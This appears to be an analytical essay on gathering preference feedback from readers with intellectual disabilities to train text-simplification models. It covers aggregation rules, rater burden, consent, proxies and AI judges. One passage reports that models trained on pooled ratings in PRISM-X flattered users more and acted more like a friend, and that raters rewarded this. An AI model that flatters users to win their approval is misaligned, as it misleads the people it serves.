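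To see how often this happens, the researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries answers selected to reflect different values. In every country, people's choices varied widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of the people. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included an answer with traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", that share rose to 60%.

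Training methods such as DPO struggled to learn these preferences from PRISM's original answers, although 21 models had written them. The methods did much better with varied answers from a single model. Zhang and colleagues used answers generated this way to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

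The German readers had a similar problem when they said that two simplified texts were too alike to choose between. Recruiting ten times as many readers would not have helped. Asking for "diverse values" probably wouldn't have either, because these readers may care about differences such as an explained word or a less childish tone. Whoever generates the texts has to know about such differences beforehand, and the readers are a good source.

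Synthetic data doesn't remove the need to ask people. *PLURAL* (2026) presents about 500,000 artificial preferences generated from a representative survey of values. In a test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the answers of models trained on this data to be more representative of their national values. But a national survey is likely to reach few people with intellectual disabilities, however many preferences a computer generates from its answers.

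### Five ways to combine two groups

A developer that has recruited enough people from each group and shown them texts that really differ still has to combine their answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the central question is what to estimate, such as an average preference, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference or some robust compromise. A developer cannot settle this question by collecting more data.

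Take an office that writes to everyone in a town and wants one style for its letters. General readers make up 99% of the town and people with intellectual disabilities 1%. Both groups have rated three styles from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

| Style | General readers | People with intellectual disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 80 | 20 |
| In-between | 60 | 50 |
| Easy Language | 40 | 75 |

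The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Style chosen | General readers get | People with intellectual disabilities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Plain language | 80 | 20 |
| Equal weight per group | Easy Language | 40 | 75 |
| Protect the worst-off group | In-between | 60 | 50 |
| Jury of 12, with 5 seats for the small group | In-between | 60 | 50 |
| Separate model for each group | Plain language and Easy Language | 80 | 75 |

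The pooled average gives plain language 79.4 points and Easy Language 40.4. It counts every person equally, and choosing the style with the higher average produces the most total satisfaction of any single style. But the small group's ratings don't affect the decision, because plain language would still win easily if that group had rated it zero.

Equal weight per group gives Easy Language 57.5 points, compared with 55 for the in-between style and 50 for plain language. One person with an intellectual disability now counts as much as 99 others, which general readers could reasonably call unfair. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer splits general readers into older and younger people with the same tastes, the small group's weight falls from a half to a third, and plain language scores highest.

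Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose three-quarters of the small group's ratings are random, with an average of 50, because its members had trouble with the slider. The group's scores for the three styles move towards the middle, to 42.5, 50 and 56.25, and plain language beats the style the group prefers, even with equal weights.

Protecting the worst-off group means choosing the style whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest scores are 20, 50 and 40, so the in-between style wins. This rule prevents the developer from sacrificing any group completely, but the worst-off group isn't always the disadvantaged one. Under Easy Language, general readers are worst off, so the rule protects them, and people with intellectual disabilities lose 25 points. The rule can also lead to a large loss for one group in exchange for a small gain for another. If both groups had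 given the in-between style 41, it would still have beaten Easy Language, even though general readers would have gained only one point and the small group would have lost 34. When a group has only a few members in the sample, its score is the most likely to be wrong, so chance may decide which style wins.

With a jury, the developer chooses openly who should decide. If jurors' ratings match their group's average, giving people with intellectual disabilities four of the 12 seats leads to plain language, five to the in-between style and six to Easy Language. Anyone can see the jury's composition and argue about it, but whoever picks the jurors can more or less pick the result. Such a jury's authority also can't come from resembling the population, although Coyne accepts that raters' roles as evidence or authority may justify weighting by group.

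All of these rules compare ratings across groups as if a score of 60 meant the same to everyone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in slider scores. Pairwise choices avoid the slider, but they don't show whether a reader slightly prefers one letter or can't understand the other at all.

### A separate model for each group

Separate models look like the obvious winner, since both groups get nearly what they want. PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, tested an extreme version in which each person had a model of their own. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's raters back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

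| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the generic model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings, plus a component for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic Llama model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic model with a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group's pooled ratings. Adding the personal component raised the average rating by only about 1.5 points. Both trained models also wrote longer answers, flattered people more and acted more like a friend, and participants tended to reward all three behaviours. Adjusting for length considerably reduced the pooled model's advantage, but the personalised model's advantage remained significant.

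This is only limited evidence that a small group needs no model of its own, because the participants differed in ways that may matter less than reading ability. They could all hold a written conversation in English, and they talked about values, controversies and their wellbeing. If the invented ratings above are roughly right, one group or the other would lose far more than 1.5 points under a shared style.

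Pooled training can still produce more than one style. Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can learn which answers people prefer for particular kinds of request. If readers who ask for "an easy version" consistently prefer Easy Language, the model can learn to write it for them without knowing their diagnosis. When the office sends a letter nobody requested, it has no such clue, so it would have to record who needs which version or send both. Gao and colleagues' objection to profiling applies to such a record. Offering a choice avoids the objection, provided that readers can find and understand the offer.

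The participants were more comfortable with personalisation based on what they had deliberately told the system. They rated such methods 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

A developer could add simulated members to a small group's dataset. PRISM-X also tested this kind of simulation, by having GPT-4o play each participant. When GPT-4o judged the same conversations, its average scores for the four models were almost identical to people's. But it picked an individual's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulation worked best for the overall average, which is also where a small group's preferences are hardest to detect.

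A separate model for people with intellectual disabilities would still be trained on an average of their feedback. The majority of the group could then outvote someone with a severe disability, just as the town outvoted the group.

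## What taking part costs the raters

A developer who wants a small group to count for more has to recruit more of its members or ask each of them for more judgements. Neither is easy when the group is people with intellectual disabilities, because many of them read slowly and there are few of them to share the work.

### The hours behind a dataset

The 15 target-group raters in the German study worked in 15 supervised sessions, with one to ten people in each. Each rater received a tablet and a login and judged pairs individually, with a coordinator in the room. They could go back to earlier pairs and submit their answers at any time. Gao and colleagues paid each rater 10 euros an hour.

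In the final evaluation, these raters judged about 60 pairs an hour and the experts about 180. One pass over the 3,009 pairs at those speeds takes the target group about 50 hours and the experts about 17. But the target group's choices were much less consistent, and by the earlier rough estimate it would need eight times as many labels to provide as much information:

| | Pairs judged | Total hours | Hours per person |
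|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts, one pass | 3,009 | 17 | 4 |
| 15 target-group raters, one pass | 3,009 | 50 | 3 |
| 15 target-group raters, eight times the labels | 24,072 | 401 | 27 |
| 15 target-group raters, 3.5 times the labels | 10,532 | 176 | 12 |

If the target group provided eight times as many labels as the experts, it would work 24 times as long. Each person would read more than 3,200 short texts, many of them nearly identical. If three people dropped out, the other twelve would need 33 hours each. The last row uses the most favourable plausible estimate of the group's consistency. The speeds are also uncertain, because only the four most consistent target-group raters took part in the final evaluation.

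Checking the raters also takes their time. At this speed, judging 42 repeated pairs takes 42 minutes. Finding out whether one person's kappa is 0.07 rather than zero would take nearly 800 repeated pairs, or about 13 hours, before that person had contributed anything new.

Wages for 401 hours come to only about 4,000 euros. Even so, experts would provide equally informative labels for less unless they charged more than 240 euros an hour, and this comparison leaves out the coordinator's time. The raters' patience is scarcer than the money. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can learn from weak preferences if there are enough of them, but that repeatedly asking people to read and compare texts makes it harder to collect enough.

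A developer could limit everyone to three hours, but would then need about 134 people, who may be hard to find. *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research* (Firman, Bigham and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 studies, including one in which Australian researchers hoped to enrol 1,000 adults with intellectual disabilities but had recruited 265 after doubling the time they had allowed.

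### Hiding the original sentence

The most obvious way to reduce the reading in the German task was to leave out the original sentence. If all three texts are about equally long, showing the original with the pair increases the reading by half. At a minute per pair, the extra reading could easily have reduced the number of pairs people finished in a session.

The drawback is that a rater can't tell whether a simplification has kept the meaning. Gao and colleagues sensibly spared the raters this work by having other people check each text against the original beforehand. But the check missed errors, as the example of the politician showed, and DPO then trains the model to write more texts like the ones raters said they understood better. Sparing the raters effort may therefore leave later readers with texts that are missing information.

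Raters who find the original useful could open it with a button or ask a coordinator to read it aloud, and nobody else would have to read it. The developer would need to record who had seen or heard it, because raters who have the original are judging something different from those who don't.

### Consent and capacity

Before each German session, the coordinator read out a consent form in simple language, so people had a fresh chance to refuse each time. Hearing a form is not the same as understanding it, though, and researchers have tested understanding in very different ways. In *Opportunities for meaningful inclusion*, Dudley, Baker and colleagues (2025) asked people to repeat back the main points of a study, including that they could stop at any time. The other results in this table come from Firman and colleagues' review:

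| Study | What people had to do | How many succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| British study, mild disability | Pass a questionnaire on capacity to consent | 5 of 85 |
| Australian study of falls | Answer questions unaided and understand the risk | 3 of 40 |
| American comparison of consent formats | Show capacity after up to three kinds of explanation | 2 of 21 |
| American health promotion study | Answer all six questions about the study | 75 of 133 |
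| Dudley and colleagues | Repeat back the main points | All but one |

Both the participants and the standard differed between the studies. In the British study, all 85 people could give a clear yes or no to taking part, and 69.4% understood what their choice would mean. A researcher who required a pass on the full questionnaire would have excluded 94% of them.

Frøkjær, Voldbjerg and colleagues (2026) write in *From Methodological Challenges to Recommendations for Future Practice* that no universal guideline settles which standard is right. For their study of life in Danish group homes, they accepted anyone who could clearly express a wish to take part. That standard seems reasonable for judging sentences about the news, where the risks are small, as long as people also know they can stop.

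It is harder to explain to raters what happens to their answers. Gao and colleagues published their data and models. A rater can ask them to delete her choices, but they can't remove her influence from a model that other people have already downloaded. Developers should tell raters this before they start, perhaps by showing them text written by a model trained on someone else's choices.

In the British study, trying to make the documents easier by breaking the information into sections or adding photographs made no significant difference. Supported decision-making, in which others help a person understand and express a choice but leave the choice to her, takes more time. Frøkjær and colleagues spent two to four days in each home before asking for consent, gave a talk in plain language and put up a poster with the researcher's photo. During the study, they kept checking that people still wanted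 to take part. In two British studies of seven men each, talking with peers and returning to the same ideas several times seemed to work best.

The law may also require someone else to agree before a person can take part. All 18 target-group readers in the tablet study by Säuberli and colleagues could legally sign for themselves. Dudley and colleagues had to contact any guardian a participant had before discussing the project. The guardian then signed the consent form and the participant signed an assent form. Guardian consent conflicts with the UN committee's view that nobody should decide in a disabled person's place, but refusing all such arrangements would exclude many people. In the Australian study with 265 participants, 89% needed another person to consent.

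### The supervisor in the room

A coordinator can explain the task again, notice when someone is tired and fix a frozen tablet. Säuberli and colleagues limited target-group sessions to five people so that one or two administrators could help everyone, while up to 12 people attended each control-group session. They also spread the work over three days and suggested a break after each text.

But the person who helps may also be hard to refuse. Frøkjær and colleagues involved a support worker in each consent conversation because participants trusted that person, and warn that people who rely on others for decisions may adopt their views. A coordinator who never looks at the screen can hardly affect which text raters choose, but may still make them reluctant to stop early or admit that they don't understand the question.

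Capotosto describes this reluctance in *From Recipient to Co-Author*, a study of eight adults at an Italian day centre who helped rewrite texts. At first, they often answered direct questions with a long silence or softened their ideas with phrases like "what do I know". He told them that his opinion was unimportant and logged moments when he might have steered them. Over the sessions, the number of contributions he classed as co-authorship rose from 12 to 73. Because he both led the groups and analysed the recordings, the counts may partly reflect his expectations. Still, if people need several sessions to trust their judgement, their first few hundred ratings may be the least informative. A developer could check this by comparing how consistent their ratings are in early and late sessions.

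Participants may worry less about having another person present than about other risks. *What's the Harm* (McDonald et al., 2017) surveyed 512 people, including adults with intellectual disabilities, relatives, service providers, researchers and members of ethics boards. The adults with intellectual disabilities were more willing to join a study in which another person's presence kept them from sharing their thoughts than one in which they felt pressured or someone else decided for them. But a rater who withholds her thoughts is a serious problem for the developer, who is paying to learn them.

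### Privacy and profiling

Gao and colleagues kept the data on university servers and argue that preferences are much easier to anonymise than personal profiles. They also claim that many countries prohibit profiling people with intellectual disabilities, but they cite no law. European Union data protection rules treat health data as especially sensitive but usually allow its use with explicit consent rather than banning it.

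It is also hard to avoid profiling raters. To measure whether a rater is consistent, the researchers have to link her answers to one another, which produces a score for how reliably she performs a mental task. The study lists such scores under codes like ta05, but with only 15 raters from one organisation, a colleague or coordinator who remembers how a rater worked might guess her code. A developer could publish only the group average, but other researchers could not then check how individual raters differed.

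Some people would rather have credit than anonymity. The participants who helped Tang and colleagues write guidelines for labelling stuttered speech all gave permission to use their real names. In McDonald's survey, researchers sharing personal information without permission was among the things that put off adults with intellectual disabilities. This supports giving raters control over their data more than it supports a blanket rule that nobody may keep a profile.

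### Pay and benefits

Paying by the hour protects slow readers. If a developer paid everyone the same amount per pair, and the German readers earned 10 euros an hour, the experts would earn 30. Whether 10 euros an hour is fair is a separate question. For comparison, Dudley and colleagues gave each person a 50-dollar gift card for a discussion of about an hour.

In Firman and colleagues' review, adults with intellectual disabilities said they valued being paid, while relatives, researchers and ethics board members worried that payment could be coercive. The worry has some basis, since one of the British studies with seven men found that payment could affect how they judged risks. But paying people little or nothing for work that a company profits from is more obviously unfair. A modest hourly wage gives people little reason to continue against their will, as long as they are paid for the time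 they have worked even if they stop early.

Payments can also affect disability benefits. One man in Dudley and colleagues' discussions feared that getting married would cost him some of his social security. Raters could have similar fears about their earnings, which would come to about 270 euros each for 27 hours at 10 euros an hour. The rules differ between countries and benefits, so a developer should check them before recruiting anyone, and let people spread the payments or limit their hours if necessary.

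### Upsetting texts

The German sentences came from news about subjects such as crime and the pandemic, and the people who prepared the pairs tried to leave out unethical texts. People who rate ableist comments, by contrast, read insults aimed at people like them. Hearing one's own voice can also be unpleasant, and Tang and colleagues asked for explicit consent before playing people recordings of their own stuttering.

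Adults with intellectual disabilities in McDonald's survey considered feeling upset less harmful than the other groups did. They were more willing to join a study that might upset them than one that treated them like children. These answers support warning people and letting them skip items rather than keeping them away. However, the survey asked about being upset by a study in general, and hours of reading abuse may be much worse than one difficult interview. In the American study of ableism, disabled people rated at most ten comments each. A rater working at 60 items an hour would reach that number in ten minutes.

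### Is the burden a reason to use experts?

One can argue that experts should do the rating because they find it easier, do this kind of work for a living and provide more information per hour. The German results strengthen this argument. The target group more often preferred the texts from before training, so their rating work brought them no visible benefit. It would be hard to defend asking them for eight times as much of the same work without first changing the task.

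But the comparison of hours is fair only if both groups are answering the same question. If the developer wants to know which text a reader finds condescending, an expert's 17 hours don't replace the reader's 50, however consistent the expert is. The burden on readers is a good reason not to ask them for anything an expert could supply equally well.

Excluding people to protect them also has drawbacks. In a review of health studies in England that Firman and colleagues cite, 77.7% of the studies excluded people with intellectual disabilities. In the Australian study of falls, caregivers declined on behalf of just over 40% of the people approached, in some cases because they thought the person had nothing valuable to contribute. Gao and colleagues needed ethics approval for the target group but not for the experts, who did the same task. Ethics review can catch real problems, but it also makes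 experts the easier choice.

Firman and colleagues write that adults with intellectual disabilities consider exclusion more harmful than the risks of research. In summarizing the survey behind this claim, McDonald reports that these adults saw more harm in not being told about a study than relatives and ethics board members did, but does not rank exclusion above the other harms. The adults were also more interested in taking part than the other groups expected. These findings are enough to show that people who refuse on someone's behalf will often guess wrong about what that person wants.

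### What participants say about taking part

Participants' comments are mostly favourable. In a Dutch survey of 508 adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, 73.5% took part because they expected to enjoy it and 71.6% because they found research important. One person told Dudley and colleagues, "since I have a voice, why not be a voice for other people". Others in the same discussions found research intimidating and wanted more support. *Opening the door to university health research* mentions self-advocates who felt that researchers had not respected them.

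These answers come from people who had agreed to take part in something. The Dutch respondents belonged to a standing survey panel, and Dudley and colleagues recruited theirs at a disability conference. In an Irish study, many of the people researchers telephoned said they were not interested.

A rating task also offers few of the pleasures that people mention, which are helping others, meeting people, learning something and being listened to. A rater may spend an hour clicking on similar sentences on a tablet and never find out what her choices changed. In one British study, people lost interest in research after earlier researchers had failed to tell them the results, and 61% of the Dutch respondents wanted to know the results of studies they had joined. A developer could at least go back to the raters, show them what the model now writes and ask whether taking part was worth their time.

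## Dividing the work between target-group raters and experts

Readers with intellectual disabilities have limited time for rating, so a developer should save it for judgements that only they can make. Experts, carers or software can supply the rest, which fits Coyne's advice to use a separate process for each kind of question. Between using only the target group and using only experts, a developer has at least five options:

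| Design | What goes in | What the target group decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, then choose | Several machine simplifications of each sentence | Which of two approved texts is easier | Experts decide which texts are acceptable |
| Separate ratings | Pairs of simplifications | Which text is easier | Experts decide which is more accurate, and the developer decides how much each quality counts |
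| Shared guidelines | Example texts, then the full set | What the rules should say | Experts decide whether a text follows the rules |
| Proxies | Pairs of simplifications | Nothing directly | Experts or carers predict what a reader would choose |
| AI judges | Pairs and written instructions | Nothing, unless readers help with the instructions | A language model picks the better text |

### Experts screen the texts and readers choose

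The German study used this design, with computational linguists as the screeners. Gao and colleagues gave them discretion to accept a text that added information if the addition was unambiguous, such as naming Joe Biden where the original mentioned only the Democratic candidate for president in 2020. The screeners therefore decided which explanations readers could choose. Some pairs still had errors of grammar or content after screening, and the researchers left those pairs out of training.

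Errors that screeners miss matter because readers can't see them. Suppose a fifth of machine simplifications omit a condition, and readers prefer an incomplete text to a complete one 70% of the time because it is shorter. Without screening, an incomplete text would beat a complete one in 22% of all pairs. If screeners catch four-fifths of the incomplete texts, this falls to about 6%, but those pairs still train the model to omit conditions.

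Screening also wastes information if the developer deletes the rejected texts. DPO trains the model only on pairs, so the model can't learn what to avoid from a deleted text. The developer could instead pair each unfaithful text with an approved version of the same sentence and record the approved one as preferred. This takes no extra rating time, since the expert has already judged both texts.

Texts that experts reject as too difficult need different treatment, because the experts may be wrong. A developer could show readers some of the accurate ones to find out whether the experts are removing versions that readers would have liked.

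### Ease and accuracy as separate rewards

In the second design, the developer trains one reward model on readers' judgements of ease and another on experts' judgements of accuracy, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores. Readers' inconsistency distorts this sum by shrinking the differences in ease scores. At the error rates estimated for the German raters, a text that every reader truly finds easier would lead by only about 0.54 in ease score, while a text that every expert considers more accurate would lead by about 1.97 in accuracy score. With equal weights, accuracy would then count nearly four times as much as ease. The developer can scale up the ease scores to correct this, but that also magnifies their noise.

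Adding the scores also lets a high score for ease make up for a serious error, so it seems safer to set a minimum score for accuracy and rank the texts that meet it by ease. DPO uses preferences between two texts instead of separate scores, but a developer can follow the same principle by using the experts' choice when one text is clearly less accurate and the readers' choice otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that readers can judge different qualities separately. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, asked people from other technical fields to compare summaries of computer science papers with GPT-4o-mini's simplifications. In 92 judgements of each quality, they favoured the simplified version 73 times for understanding and 70 times for simplicity, but only 36 times for naturalness.

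Computer science experts then edited 47 of the summaries, in which the words that readers had found difficult were marked. The edited texts were almost a grade harder than the machine's by the Flesch-Kincaid formula (13.0 against 12.1). In one example, the machine had replaced "computational lexicon" with "computer-based dictionary", and the expert changed it back. The expert may have been right about the meaning, but Im and Färber evaluated the edited texts with automatic measures, so it is unclear how readers would have judged them. The last editor decides the balance between ease and accuracy, so readers should see the text again after an expert changes it.

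### Readers help write the rules

Readers who help write the guidelines that experts apply can influence far more texts than they could rate themselves. People who stutter helped write guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. This approach fails if the experts can't apply the guidelines consistently.

Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues, in *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*, trained three master's students in language studies to check machine-written French texts against 36 criteria, most of them from the European Easy-to-Read guidelines. The students' agreement was barely above chance, with an average alpha of 0.07, and reached only 0.20 when the researchers combined the scores and reduced them to two values. Ledoyen and colleagues suggest that the criteria were too many and too abstract, and that training raters together with disabled users might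 help. More experienced experts might also have agreed more often.

If experts disagree this much about whether a text follows a rule, readers gain little from helping to write the rule. A short list of rules, each with good and bad examples picked by readers, would probably work better. Readers also need to check some of the results, because a rule that sounds sensible in a workshop can produce bad sentences. The European Easy-to-Read label already requires approval from both experts and the target audience.

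### Asking someone else what the reader would choose

A proxy answers on another person's behalf. Most research on proxies for people with intellectual disabilities is about quality of life, but some is about comprehension. *Exploring Concepts of Understanding in the Working Practice*, a survey of British speech and language therapists, cites several studies from around 2000 in which care staff overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities understood. It also cites a study in which teachers' observations of children's comprehension matched standardised test results. A carer who overestimates comprehension, as those staff did, would approve texts that are too difficult.

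When the subject is quality of life, proxies tend to err in the other direction. *Exploring the views of being a proxy* reports evidence that they give lower ratings than people with intellectual disabilities give themselves. The size of the disagreement depends on the topic:

- In Ireland, *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* found a correlation of 0.80 between self-reports and observers' reports overall. It was 0.91 for independence and 0.69 for wellbeing.
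- A review of studies on Down syndrome, *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, found the largest disagreement on independence, especially among younger adults who felt that their caregivers held them back.

These findings can both be right because a correlation measures whether observers put people in roughly the same order, which can be high even if they overrate everyone's independence.

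If an expert's scores for texts correlated with a reader's at 0.69, and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the two would put a random pair of texts in the same order about 74% of the time. By the earlier estimate, the German readers' own clicks matched their underlying preferences only about 63% of the time. But two versions of one sentence are much harder to tell apart than two people's lives. Models trained on the German experts' choices predicted the readers' choices no better than chance, so proxies have yet to show that they can do this task.

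A proxy can give her own opinion or answer as she thinks the other person would. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses* tried both with relatives of 63 residents of aged-care homes, 41 of whom had cognitive impairment. Either way, the relatives rated the residents' quality of life lower, on average, than the residents did. A developer who wants to know which text a reader would choose should still ask proxies "Which text would she choose?" rather than "Which text is better for her?", but shouldn't rely on the wording to remove their bias.

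Proxies are most needed when people can't answer for themselves, which is also when the proxies' answers are hardest to check. People with profound intellectual disabilities, for example, can't report their own quality of life, so there is no basis for calling one group of proxies more accurate than another, as *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* points out.

### AI judges and simulated raters

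*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* shows that a developer can build preference data without human raters. Four language models simplified each source text, and Qwen3-32B then chose the best and worst versions according to a written policy. One policy rewarded simpler words in an otherwise unchanged sentence, while another rewarded broader rewriting. This produced 8,000 sentence-level preference pairs for each policy, more than twice as many as in the German study. Small models trained on such pairs matched or surpassed GPT-5 on automatic measures.

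The results suggest that an AI judge can apply a policy consistently enough for a model to learn it. They don't show that the policy suits people with intellectual disabilities, since the researchers designed it for second-language learners. For whole documents, however, the researchers gave the judge an example simplification, because they assumed users would struggle to describe the mix of edits they wanted. A group of readers could choose that example, and the judge could then apply their preferences to thousands of texts.

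A simulated rater has a more ambitious job. The developer tells a language model to answer as a person with an intellectual disability would, and treats its answers as that person's. Nobody seems to have tested this against the choices of real readers with intellectual disabilities, and the nearest evidence is discouraging:

- In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated average ratings well but individuals' favourites poorly.
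- *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with human experts at assessing neurodevelopmental disorders. The models rated themselves as much more intellectually humble than the experts did (41.4 against 29.0), yet this humility did not go with more coherent decisions in either group.

The second study had the models act as assessors rather than as disabled people, so it is only indirect evidence about simulated raters. A more basic problem is that a language model can interpret "until further notice" correctly and has to predict who would misunderstand it. If its predictions are based on what other people have written about disability, the simulated reader may be a stereotype.

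Testing a simulated rater would take answers from real readers, though perhaps not many. If readers are as inconsistent as in the German study, a perfect simulation would match about 63% of their clicks, and roughly 60 clicks could distinguish it from guessing. Distinguishing a mediocre one that matched 55% would take about 400 clicks. Until someone runs such a test, AI judges seem better suited to the experts' tasks, such as comparing a text with its original, where a person can verify the AI's answers.

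### One text at a time

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for a single text. It takes its name from two psychologists who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, which in outline is

good text: loss = λ_good × [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z))]

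bad text: loss = λ_bad × [1 − sigmoid(β(z − r))]

Here r is the same log-ratio as in DPO, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training makes good texts more likely and bad texts less likely, relative to that point. The two λ values let a developer correct for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that training on them with their method, KTO, matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But when they compared DPO with several older methods, preference training gave virtually no improvement over supervised fine-tuning alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, about the size of the German models. They expected larger gains from better starting models.

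Gao and colleagues suggest KTO as a way to reduce how much raters have to read, and propose testing it by splitting their existing pairs into separately labeled texts. They left this for future work, so whether it would help on the German data is unknown. Splitting the pairs would add no information, and it would label the rejected text "bad" even when the rater liked both texts and only slightly preferred the other.

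KTO does handle accidental clicks better than DPO in one respect. Suppose a reader marks a text as bad by mistake, but the other data have made the model much more likely to produce that text (r − z = 30, with β at 0.1). KTO then gives the label less than a fifth of the weight it would have at the reference point, whereas DPO gives such a click extra weight.

Collecting new labels for single texts instead of pairs would halve the reading, but readers who tend to say yes would call nearly everything good, a problem that pairs avoid. "Is this text good?" is a yes-no question, and most of Rubin's participants contradicted themselves when answering questions in that format. Developers can use the λ values to balance the number of labels, but not to tell which yeses were sincere. They should compare the two formats with a few dozen readers before switching, and include some obviously bad texts.

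### Spoken feedback and fewer comparisons

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while it fetched things in a kitchen. Participants watched videos of the robot and gave feedback in three ways:

| Method | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Complete |
| Choosing between pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
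| Speaking or typing freely | 6 min 16 s | Complete, with 4 to 226 words per person |

A language model turned the free comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and they found free feedback much less tiring than the comparisons. The questionnaire was faster, though, and the researchers did not test whether free feedback made the robot behave better than the other methods did.

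For simplified text, one remark such as "I don't know what a finance officer is" could be as useful as many clicks, because a developer could turn it into a rule about explaining job titles and generate hundreds of pairs from it. But all ten participants had finished high school, and they averaged 33.9 out of 35 on a scale of cognitive functioning. Some people with intellectual disabilities will find it harder to explain a problem than to point at it, and a language model that fills in the rest of their explanation may misstate what they meant. The developer should read the rule back to them, with an example, before using it.

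Adaptive selection, which uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, can also reduce the number of comparisons. The robot study used 153 comparisons, the number of pairs among 18 items. If a person's answers were perfectly consistent, an adaptive method could rank 18 items in about 53 comparisons. With an error rate of 37%, any method would need more than 1,000, according to information theory. Shankar and colleagues argue that even adaptive methods demand too much of people with severe impairments, though they did not try one.

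Another problem is that adaptive software usually selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, and the outcome may be uncertain because the texts are nearly the same. German readers found such pairs hard to judge. A developer should first remove pairs without a clear difference, then let the software choose among the rest.

### Guidance during writing and review afterwards

In *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe a system in which people can accept or reject simpler words, ask for shorter sentences and correct distorted meanings while a language model writes. Software then scores the text, and fixed rules determine whether an expert must review it. One rule requires review when a text scores above 80 for readability but below 0.85 on BERTScore, because the text may have become easier to read by losing meaning. The experts'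 corrections are used to revise the model's instructions or to train it.

Experts also check 5–10% of the texts that would otherwise go out automatically, and no text about a high-risk subject, such as drug doses, goes out without review. These precautions are sensible, but the thresholds need adjusting. Five of the six preference-trained German models averaged below 0.85 on BERTScore, so a similar rule might send experts far more texts than they could review. Moreno and Martínez expect developers to adjust the thresholds for each audience and subject.

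The framework also includes a quality index that weights readability at 0.4 and faithfulness and structure at 0.3 each. A text with perfect readability and structure but only 0.5 for faithfulness would score 0.85, ahead of a text with 0.8 on all three. A separate minimum for faithfulness would prevent this.

Moreno and Martínez illustrate the workflow with one example but do not test the whole workflow with readers. In the example, the software replaces the Spanish word for administrative procedures with a colloquial word for paperwork, and the review restores a more precise phrase.

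The framework draws on earlier experiments in which 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged possible synonyms for difficult words. The older adults rejected every suggestion in 16.6% of cases, and the people with intellectual disabilities did so in 7.6%. Moreno and Martínez suggest that people with intellectual disabilities may be more flexible. A habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern, so a developer should rule that out before concluding that they approved of the synonyms they accepted.

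### What 100 hours would buy

Suppose a developer can pay for 100 hours of rating in total. Readers judge 60 pairs an hour and experts 180, as in the German evaluation. Suppose also that an expert can check 150 single texts an hour against their originals, and that 80% of the texts are faithful. The table compares screening with separate ratings, assuming for simplicity that experts make no mistakes:

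| | Screen, then choose | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 50 | 25 |
| Expert labels | 7,500 texts checked | 4,500 accuracy choices |
| Target-group hours | 50 | 75 |
| Target-group labels | 3,000 ease choices | 4,500 ease choices |
| Ease choices between two faithful texts | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| Hours per reader, with 15 readers | 3.3 | 5 |

Separate ratings produce 50% more reader labels than screening, but 36% of the pairs contain at least one unfaithful text. Removing those pairs leaves the developer with slightly fewer useful judgements of ease than screening provides, even though the readers have worked 25 more hours. Screening also leaves 1,500 rejected texts, which the developer can pair with approved ones to teach the model accuracy.

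If models were more accurate and 95% of texts were faithful, separate ratings would yield about 4,060 choices about which of two faithful texts is easier, compared with about 3,260 from screening. Screening would still use readers' time better, because every pair they judged would be usable.

At the German readers' level of consistency, 3,000 choices carry about as much information as 370 from experts. Improving the readers' task may therefore be better than adding more pairs. If a language model checked the 7,500 texts and experts rechecked a tenth of them, the experts would need 5 hours instead of 50. The developer could spend the other 45 hours asking readers why they chose one text over another.
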